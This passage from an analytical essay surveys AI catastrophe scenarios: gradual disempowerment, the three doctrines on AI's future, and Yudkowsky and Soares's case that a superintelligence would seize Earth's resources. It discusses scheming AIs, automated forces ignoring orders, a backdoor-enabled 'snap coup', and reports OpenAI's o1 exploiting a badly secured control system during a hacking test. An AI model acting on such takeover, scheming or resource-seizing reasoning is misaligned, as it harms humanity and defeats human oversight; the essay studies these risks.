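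The grid helped Critch and Tsimerman find dangers that other writers had neglected. For example, an AI that runs the world might stop, because of a bug or because it has finished its task, and everything that depends on it would stop too. If enough people died, this would be an unintentional omnicide, but few people would think of it from the word "unintentional" alone.

Another neglected danger is a "young" AI, only slightly more capable than people, that causes a catastrophe to stop its rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that about 100 teams will build human-level AI at evenly spaced times over two years, which puts about seven days between one team and the next. An AI with a week's lead might start a nuclear war because it had no time for a subtler plan. The number of teams is a rough guess, and several teams could easily succeed at almost the same time, but the danger doesn't depend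 on a gap of exactly seven days.

Their scenarios also raise new questions about Critch and Tsimerman's tree. Suppose two AIs go to war, aiming only to destroy each other, but their weapons also kill all humans. Whether this is intentional omnicide depends on whether destroying an AI counts as killing.

Turchin and Denkenberger also deal with overlaps differently. They point out that accidents usually have several causes, from weak regulation to a programmer's mistake, but that one cause usually contributes most and should receive most of the prevention effort. Finding the main cause takes more judgment than picking the earliest category that fits, but it is probably the better rule for someone trying to prevent the next disaster.

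Turchin and Denkenberger think some of the most serious scenarios are probably missing, and the large number they found makes them expect more. Most of the grid's 80 cells are empty. An empty cell could mean that nothing can go wrong there, or that nobody has thought of a scenario for it yet. They deliberately left some gaps in their discussion of AI-driven computer viruses to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

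## Survival without power: gradual disempowerment and the three doctrines

People could lose power to AI without being wiped out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of how this might happen, argues that companies, governments and individuals could hand over power bit by bit, without any AI rebellion, because AI does one job after another better or more cheaply than people do.

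Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why society serves people as well as it does. One is that people steer it on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that economies, states and cultures have never been able to function without people, and so have had to keep them alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI ends it, deliberate control weakens too, since a strike, for example, achieves little if nobody needs the strikers.

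### The economy, the state and culture

For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives businesses a reason to produce those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI could eventually do nearly all of those too. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that didn't, and people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon have.

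Wages may be a poor early indicator of disempowerment. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

The loss of power can be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay as rich or get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share of income fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same, but workers' spending would direct a much smaller part of production. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making things that only humans use. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they don't understand or influence.

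Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Their need for skilled workers and willing troops gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. An automated state could raise taxes from AI companies and use machines to keep order. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones.

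Countries that live off oil already show part of this pattern, since a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia, where most citizens are well off by world standards but still can't vote their government out. The oil states are therefore better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

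Armed forces could follow the same course. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders will conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and possibly cheaper. Operations would then become too complex for anyone to oversee.

Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A cult that kills its members loses the people who would have recruited others, and this has limited how harmful a belief can be and still last. If AIs wrote, recommended and discussed most of what circulates, an ideology hostile to humans could spread without human believers.

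Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney. But people made Sydney famous, so the case shows that AI models can pass on a cultural pattern, not that such a pattern can thrive without us.

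### How each loss speeds the others

If one of these systems stops serving people, they could use another to correct it, but this can weaken their position elsewhere. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Voters could demand more power over the state in return, but this would leave it more exposed to whatever an AI-made culture led them to want.

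In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit describes a shell game in which people who doubt that the economy will look after us point to the state, and people who doubt the state point to culture and democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the same cause weakens all three systems at once. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby and advertise for more of it, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and attitudes to smoking.

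Humans could lose power gradually without any AI planning it. Companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people turn to AI companions for their endless patience. Each of these systems could do exactly what its user asked, and anyone who refused to use AI would lose ground to those who used it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, gave an earlier account of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half, AI makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. For example, the police reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes, and investors own fortunes on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking the money has changed something. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

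In the second half, training produces AIs that seek influence and behave well only until a crisis makes it safe for them to stop. Even this could happen without bloodshed. For example, generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

Kulveit objects when people treat his argument as a retelling of Christiano's. Christiano described what he expected if developers failed to make AIs that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if developers succeeded.

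### Owners and rulers

The economic part of the argument has drawn the most direct criticism. The researcher Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can have an income without wages. Some will still own companies and other assets, and if AIs earn nothing, all income will go to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can copy them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

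Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and the state is one of the institutions in doubt. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The co-author also said that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, so the public could miss the largest gains. Another commenter answered that such laws keep out AIs at least as effectively. This seems right, and it supports Davidson's conclusion that wealth would collect in the hands of the few people who already own the right assets.

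Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment mostly leads to rule by a few humans through AI, unless the AIs have the wrong goals. Nobody would need to stage a coup, because those few could let the market run while everyone else lost their bargaining power. But he finds it hard to see how they would lose power too. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, few enough to make a deal, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

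Kulveit doubts that these few would be in charge. The British government does much of its work in the name of the King, who has very little say in it. An AI that worked for a ministry would serve the ministry's interests, and a president could end up as ceremonial as a monarch. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which makes their history a better model for a violent takeover.

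The comparison is also weak because Parliament wanted the power that the kings lost, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody has to want it. Kulveit therefore still needs to explain why a president who noticed the change couldn't give the AIs new instructions. Another co-author gives the best answer in the discussion, which is that a ruler might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rulers who refused such bargains would fall behind their rivals, so even far-sighted rulers might feel forced to accept them.

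### Noticing and resisting

Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it has begun, and they will have powerful AI to help them, which means much of the work can wait.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. The next people to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals, who could be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide decline unlikely. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock more easily than the United States.

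Past resistance is good evidence of future conflict, but weaker evidence that the resisters will win. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to defend it, which would set humans against each other. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated surveillance and policing could stop a revolt before it began. A country that held back on its own might also fall behind economically and militarily, in which case differences between countries would delay the outcome more than prevent it.

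People might not see the problem in time either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush from one visible crisis to the next while people's role in the economy slowly disappears. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people's wishes come largely from their culture, so if AI changed the culture, they might come to want what they got and never feel that they had lost anything.

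This could well happen, but the argument is hard to disprove, because even a perfectly happy population would count as evidence for it. Testing it requires measures that don't depend on whether anyone complains. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular films, songs and articles that humans create.

Davidson argues that even a complete handover might be no loss, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI take over decisions it would make better. Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If it served the US government as an institution, officials would just approve whatever it proposed, and if it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson would give everyone an AI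 that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Neither side has explained how to make powerful institutions respect those AIs' requests.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, appeared at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It classifies experts' beliefs about the future rather than the possible futures themselves, and disempowerment has a less prominent place in its classification.

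The *dominance doctrine* holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to defeat everyone else with little loss. By then AI would be doing AI research, so a small lead would keep growing until nobody could catch up. Supporters of the doctrine assume that the builders can control the superintelligence.

According to the *extinction doctrine*, they can't. Humanity loses control of superintelligence, and then it dies out or loses its power for good.

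Supporters of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over some or most human work without overturning the present order. In their view, separate countries would still exist, and people would still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

Amadori and colleagues admit that the second name is not strictly accurate, because the doctrine includes futures in which the human species survives. They keep it because people in this camp predict extinction most often, and because the other outcomes the camp predicts are "of similar magnitude and irrevocability to extinction". *Gradual Disempowerment* is their source for the mildest of these other outcomes.

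But an argument close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about the state also appears under the replacement doctrine. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once the powerful can produce wealth without workers, they have less reason to provide people with education or freedom, a problem they call the "intelligence curse." Citizens' loss of bargaining power could therefore fall under either doctrine, depending on how far the process goes.

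Two questions are enough to reconstruct the three doctrines: whether AI is transformative enough to end the present order and, if so, whether humans keep control of it. The table adds a further condition because each of the two doctrines based on a "yes" to the first question covers only part of its branch.

| Does AI end the present order? | Do humans keep control of it? | Further condition | Doctrine |
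|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | Replacement |
| yes | yes | One actor defeats or outranks all others | Dominance |
| yes | yes | Many actors share control | none |
| yes | no | Humanity dies out or is subjugated | Extinction |
| yes | no | The AI treats humans well | none |

The first question has to be about AI's impact, not about when superintelligence arrives. *Three main views on the future of AI*, a forum post on the same classification, links the replacement doctrine to a belief that AI progress will soon level off. The conference paper treats the doctrine more broadly and includes essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as examples. Both men expect dramatic progress, but in their essays countries and markets survive it.

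In the first missing future, several countries or companies have superintelligence under control and none can defeat the rest. They might keep the peace as nuclear powers have done, or compete so hard that they slide into gradual disempowerment. In the second, AI takes over and treats people well, like Tegmark's benevolent dictator or the AIs of Singularia. Davidson's hope for a handover to aligned AI is close to this, so at least one researcher takes such a future seriously. A reader of the forum post wondered whether the list was exhaustive and thought it left out some minority views, but Amadori and colleagues only claim to describe the main views.

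The second question also depends on which humans keep control. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that won the race might suffer a "snap coup", in which whoever controlled its superintelligence overthrew the government. A single engineer with a hidden way into the system might be able to do this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as our collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine our future. By that definition, the engineer's rule would be a loss of control even though the AI would obey a human. Rule by a few can therefore fall on either side of the line between dominance and extinction.

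### Whether disempowerment and extinction belong together

The claim that both outcomes are irrevocable is only partly convincing. Nobody can undo extinction, but permanent disempowerment is irrevocable only because its definition includes the word "permanent". In a real case, calling disempowerment permanent would be a prediction that people will never regain power, and that prediction could be wrong. Survivors might regain power if the AIs in charge broke down, turned on each other or handed it back.

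What people would lose depends on how severe the disempowerment is and on what one values. Relative disempowerment could mean a long and prosperous life with no say in the future, which most people would surely prefer to death. But those who care most about what civilization might achieve over millions of years may see little difference. In a scenario that Davidson constructs to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, everyone is still alive, but AIs put more than 99% of resources to uses that humans don't value. If the best possible future is worth 100 points, this one 1 and extinction 0, then this future is only one point better than extinction, even though eight billion people survive in it.

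The best reason to merge the two is that disempowerment may be a stage on the way to extinction. People without power would survive only while someone or something else left them enough food, land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow, and cite Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that kills everyone. That is one researcher's guess, but there is some reason to take it seriously. Even terrible governments have seldom killed most of their citizens, perhaps partly because they needed those people.

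However, keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligent economy's resources. Davidson expects even imperfectly aligned AIs to follow an instruction to keep humans alive. If he is right, humans could remain disempowered for a very long time without going extinct, and a list with a single entry for disempowerment and extinction would leave out the main feature of that world, which is that people survive without power.

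The two outcomes also call for partly different precautions, though never building superintelligence would prevent it from causing either. Arms control could help with both. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in command of their weapons, since human control helped to prevent nuclear war.

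Other measures address only one of the dangers. Protecting laboratories from theft makes an engineered plague less likely but doesn't give people a say in government. Taxes on AI, compulsory human oversight and faster democratic procedures could preserve people's influence, but they wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

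A measure can even reduce one danger by increasing the other. Suppose governments let a single AI police the world to prevent wars and engineered plagues. This might cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% and raise the chance of permanent disempowerment from 10% to 16%. A forecast that combined the two would stay at 20%.

A single category for extinction and disempowerment is enough for Amadori and colleagues' purpose, because the people they describe all believe that humans will lose control, but a list of outcomes should separate the two. Disempowerment may also be harder to foresee. In the discussion of his post, Davidson suggested that AI advisers are more likely to warn leaders that everyone will die than that the future will be much worse than it could have been.

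## One predicted outcome: Yudkowsky and Soares on goal capture and departure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict one future rather than listing several, because they think it is far more likely than all the others. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI smarter than humans would most likely consume the Earth "for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipe out humanity in the process.

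Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which goal a superintelligence would pursue, and they don't think it matters much. They expect nearly every goal to lead it to take the resources people need to live. This is goal capture, with extinction as a side effect. If they are right, most of the futures Tegmark and others describe are too unlikely to plan for. Departure is the most direct challenge to this view, because the universe is enormous and an AI with strange goals could perhaps pursue them elsewhere.

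### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of goal capture, the paperclip maximizer, dates from 2003, but sources disagree about who came up with it. According to the online reference entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the futurist mailing list Extropians. Another entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, credits Nick Bostrom with describing it first. Yudkowsky's earliest known message on the subject is from March 2003, and Bostrom's paper came out the same year. In 2018 Yudkowsky said on a podcast that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. The two used the example to make different points, so they may have thought of it independently.

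Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was concerned with superintelligences that lack the goal of helping humanity. The builders might deliberately make one that serves only them. Or well-meaning programmers might mistakenly give it the top goal of making paperclips, and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind. In his version, people try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks completely arbitrary to us, such as making tiny molecules in the shape of paperclips. Researchers call Bostrom's case a failure of *outer alignment* (the programmers specified the wrong goal) and Yudkowsky's a failure of *inner alignment* (the AI acquired a goal that nobody specified). Programmers could avoid the first by never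 telling an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, but careful instructions would not prevent the second.

Paperclips suit both versions because people don't have strong feelings about them. If the AI destroyed the world while trying to cure cancer instead, readers would argue about cancer.

Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that such an AI would be a catastrophe for humanity but doubts that it would leave a dead universe full of paperclips. Making them on that scale might require exploration and cooperation. Rogue machines could escape and evolve, as some viruses may have evolved from pieces of cells, and could even develop a culture. Goal capture therefore refers to what the AI is trying to do with its resources, and the resulting world could still contain things people would value.

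### From one goal to a thousand

The example depends on two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and ultimate goals can vary independently. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Better planning helps a mind that wants paperclips get more of them, but doesn't make it want something else. The thesis is only that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

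The other claim is that most goals require resources. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more with more computers, and an AI whose goal is to protect a painting can protect it better with more guards. Both AIs need energy and raw materials, which people also need.

In a comment to Aaronson and Barak, Yudkowsky objected that a dangerous AI need not have one simple goal. He imagined an AI with thousands of small desires. It could easily satisfy 90% of them, but the other 10% would use up all the nearby galaxies, and the best result it could achieve would not include happy humans. He added that he is much the same from a paperclip maximizer's point of view. He would like to fill the galaxies with intelligent beings who know happiness and empathy, and none of the many wishes that make up this goal involves paperclips.

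Barak replied that a thousand such goals are basically the same as one, but he doubts that they would be so strong. He wrote that humanity can't think of a single goal for which it would use up all the nearby galaxies, and that most people would recoil from using up even the Earth. People have learned to conserve species and resources, partly because nobody knows what will turn out to be useful. Barak expects AIs to be just as uncertain about the distant future and just as careful, like a university managing an endowment that has to last for centuries.

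His claim about humanity is odd, because Yudkowsky had just described a goal of that kind as his own. The point about uncertainty is better, but such uncertainty may not protect anyone. An AI that thought it might need humans one day could store our DNA and scans of our brains and still use the planet for something else.

Another reader, Shion Arita, asked why an AI would want galaxies. Humans may want to expand because natural selection favoured creatures that spread. Nobody selects AIs for spreading, so Arita saw no reason for most of their possible goals to require so much.

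### Goals that are never satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles canisters of it. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, since there is usually something left to improve. Someone with both wishes will still want more resources after getting enough oxygen.

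Suppose an AI has 1,000 goals and judges a future by adding up how well it meets each of them. If *r* is the amount of energy it controls, its total score is

U(r) = u₁(r) + u₂(r) + … + u₁₀₀₀(r).

Suppose an AI has 1,000 goals, and one nuclear power plant produces enough energy to fully meet 999 of them. If the score for the last goal keeps rising with every extra unit of energy, however slightly, the total score does too. One goal that the AI can never fully meet is enough to make the whole set unlimited. The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is to have at least one like this.

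Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited effort. An AI whose only goal is for a particular car to be red could keep using energy to become more certain that it is red, and then to build defences so that nobody can paint it blue. It might also guard the car against aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

The argument shows that such an AI would prefer more resources to fewer, other things being equal. But even if one small goal makes the AI want unlimited resources, another small goal can outweigh it and save us. For example, if taking the last of the Earth's resources would add a billionth to the AI's score, and a faint dislike of killing people would subtract a millionth, the AI would do better to leave those resources alone.

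Some people hope to build an AI that is easily satisfied. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. A lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that would take the least effort. And if a company such as OpenAI built a lazy AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The argument is strong because it doesn't require most superintelligences to be greedy. A hundred contented ones would not protect the Earth from one that wanted everything, unless they were willing and able to stop it.

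Yudkowsky's evidence that training makes AIs persistent is weaker, because it shows how hard a system may work toward a goal but not that the goal has no limit. In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 with a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of text on another computer, but a bug kept that computer from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly secured control system and used it to start a new copy of the computer with a command that displayed the text. The model was resourceful, but its task was finished once it had the text. He also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn but has nothing more to gain after checkmate.

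### Counting possible goals

Nothing so far shows which goals a superintelligence would have. One common answer, which *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, is that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of goals it could have are compatible with human survival. On this view, we should expect training to produce other goals unless we have a good reason to think it won't.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They focus on an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share our aims until it can safely pursue its own. In a report on the subject, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that there are more ways to be a schemer than an honest AI, because schemers can have almost any goal while honest AIs need fairly specific ones.

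Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would also prove that AI can't learn to add. Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network saw only 992 examples. Almost every assignment that gets those 992 right is wrong about nearly all the rest, yet the network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

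Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though they are often very similar to networks that do well on new examples. So we can't tell much about where training will end up by counting the possibilities.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies more on a looser version of the counting argument, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with one. They answer that people once said the same about networks that fail to generalize. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, also rejects the counting argument and worries that campaigners in Washington are asking for laws based on unsound reasoning.

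Their critics have a good reply. Engineers had to discover the methods that make networks generalize, and before they did, it was reasonable to expect trouble. They could also fail as often as they liked, which may not be possible with a superintelligence. Addition is an unusually easy case, because anyone can check the network's answers on new problems. It is much harder to check what an AI would want if it had the power to do anything.

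An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned an unintended goal, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky fears. But the goal it learned, going right, was closely related to getting the coin, unlike a goal picked at random from all possible goals.

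The criticism damages only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Their argument about satisfaction explains what an AI would do if it didn't care about people, and it doesn't depend on counting anything. They still need a reason to think that the AI won't care. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their book, criticizes them for relying on an analogy with evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. This is partly fair. Nobody can test in advance what a superintelligence will do, but researchers can test how training affects the goals of weaker systems, and the results so far don't show that it produces arbitrary goals.

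### AIs that leave

Novelists and film-makers imagined departure long before anyone argued for it. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars. The machine loses interest in strategy, lectures on humanity's shortcomings and finally falls silent. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the AI that runs his computer and phone. She outgrows him and leaves with the other AIs for somewhere humans can't follow.

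Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, defended departure as a serious prediction in a 2015 essay, *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*. He argued that species fight mostly because they compete for the same resources or behave irrationally, whereas a superintelligence would be rational and would need different things from us. Cold is good for cooling computers, a vacuum is good for making electronics, and sunlight is stronger and steadier in space. A journey of several hundred years to another star would be no great obstacle to an AI that never dies. He thought moving somewhere better suited to electronics would make more sense for the AI than fighting over the Earth.

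World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), an early reply to Svedic, points out that a new AI would start on Earth, where people control the energy and the land. The article argues that conflict is more likely than separation, because the AI would need some of both before it could go anywhere, and people might refuse to hand them over. This is a real gap in Svedic's argument.

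Ten years later, the same blog took the opposite view in *when machines won't need us anymore*, which describes departure as perhaps the most likely outcome, though the AI withdraws into a virtual universe it creates instead of flying away. The AI leaves because it finds our rules idiotic, our leaders greedy and our questions inane. But these are reasons a clever, irritable human might have for leaving. Nothing suggests that a superintelligence would be bored or offended by us, and if it were, it could silence us without leaving.

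Moving into a simulated world wouldn't end the competition for resources either. The simulation has to run on real computers, and the AI could use more of them to make its world larger, faster or safer from interruption. If it wanted any of those things without limit, it would want the Earth's matter and the Sun's light as much as a paperclip maximizer does.

Other people who expect departure take comfort from the fact that humans mostly ignore jellyfish and plankton and have never tried to exterminate them. But humans have wiped out many rainforest species they also ignored. Most of the creatures humans ignore are also safe partly because humans can't do much with them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares notes that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same atoms into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cows may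 fall, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car.

In *ai in a post humanity world*, a superintelligence that aims to survive and grow concludes within about a year that Earth's resources are limited and that it has to expand into space. Humans continue to live on Earth only because the author assumes that the AI permits it, an assumption that needs explaining.

### Leaving a guard behind

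If an AI leaves, the people who built it can probably build another superintelligence, which might become a dangerous rival. Soares gives this as a separate reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them all forever while they try to evade surveillance.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied in the comments that several superintelligent police officers watching each human would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. The departing AI could therefore leave a guard behind. It could instead destroy every computer chip and chip factory as it left, as in a future that a reader of Aaronson and Barak's post described.

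If a guard only prevented another superintelligence, this outcome would become something like Tegmark's gatekeeper scenario. If the guard also decided what people could study, build or say, the outcome would be disempowerment.

Without a guard to stop people from building another superintelligence, departure may not be a stable outcome. Suppose that each superintelligence has a 90% chance of leaving peacefully, and that people build another each time one leaves. The chance that ten in a row leave peacefully is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Departure would be stable only if people stopped building superintelligences after the first one left, or if someone stopped them.

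### The Earth and space

Yudkowsky's answer to Svedic, which he gave to a journalist in 2015, was that a paperclip maximizer always prefers one more paperclip. However many it has made elsewhere, it could still make more from the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in the supplement with chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of space without the chimpanzees' forests, and many people care about chimpanzees, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered. People could take the forests without giving up their own land, and an AI could likewise use the Earth as well as the asteroids and the other planets.

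The AI would probably start with the Earth, because it would already be here. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems might dig up our planet to build its first spacecraft.

Soares adds that living things are a source of energy. He recalls, though he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of plants and animals releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. But this is a poor reason to expect our deaths, because if he is right, all life on Earth holds at most about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few thousandths of a second.

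The Sun offers far more energy than the Earth does. A superintelligence might surround it with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches all its light. The Earth would then go dark and freeze, even if the AI never touched it, so the AI would have to leave a gap in the collectors to keep us alive.

The cost of the gap is easy to calculate. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of πR². With *R* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the Earth's share of the light is

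πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little less than half a billionth. (The gap in a simple shell would have to be larger, because the Sun is not a single point, but collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the Earth.)

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of his $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't, and his wealth is no reason to expect it. By the same reasoning, the size of the solar system is no reason to expect an AI to spare us any sunlight, because that depends on the AI's goals.

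Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, which would be about 0.06% of his fortune. That is 1.3 million times the share of its resources that the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that his argument is about goals Arnault doesn't have. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy than that.

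The comparison is still a little unfair to us, because a stranger asking for $77 wants something new, while humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. A better comparison might be a billionaire who takes over your tiny company, makes a fortune from it and then has to decide whether to pay you a pension of $77 a year. Many people would pay, but they would do so because they felt they owed you something, and an AI may or may not share that human feeling.

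Yudkowsky's argument works well against the claim he was answering, that superintelligences would leave us alone simply because space is big. He also points out that an AI that did care about us would hardly need a big solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the Sun's whole output were Arnault's fortune, this would be less than a twentieth of a cent. Yudkowsky uses the figure to show that the AI's attitude matters and the size of the Sun doesn't, but it also shows that even a slight reason to spare us might be enough.

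### Trade

People might be able to trade for their sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs less time than Sylvania to make either a hotdog or a bun. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

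The law assumes, however, that both countries go on existing. It compares trade with no trade, but not with Freedonia taking Sylvania's land, which might gain Freedonia even more. Suppose a person's work is worth $1 a day to an AI, but the AI could get $5 a day from the land and sunlight that keep the person alive. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains most by taking the land and sunlight. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

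If people could fight back effectively, taking the land might cost the AI more than the extra $4, and it would do better to trade. The threat of resistance may protect us against an AI only slightly stronger than we are, but it is hard to see how it would protect us against one that could defeat us using almost no resources.

In his comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano suggested a stranger kind of trade. Humans might keep control of their AIs and become very powerful. They could then create simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated humanity, and reward the AIs that spare people. A real AI that had just won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thought there was a one in a million chance that it was, and the reward was worth 1% of everything it could otherwise have, sparing us would bring an expected gain of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. That is about 22 times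 what it would lose by leaving us the sunlight.

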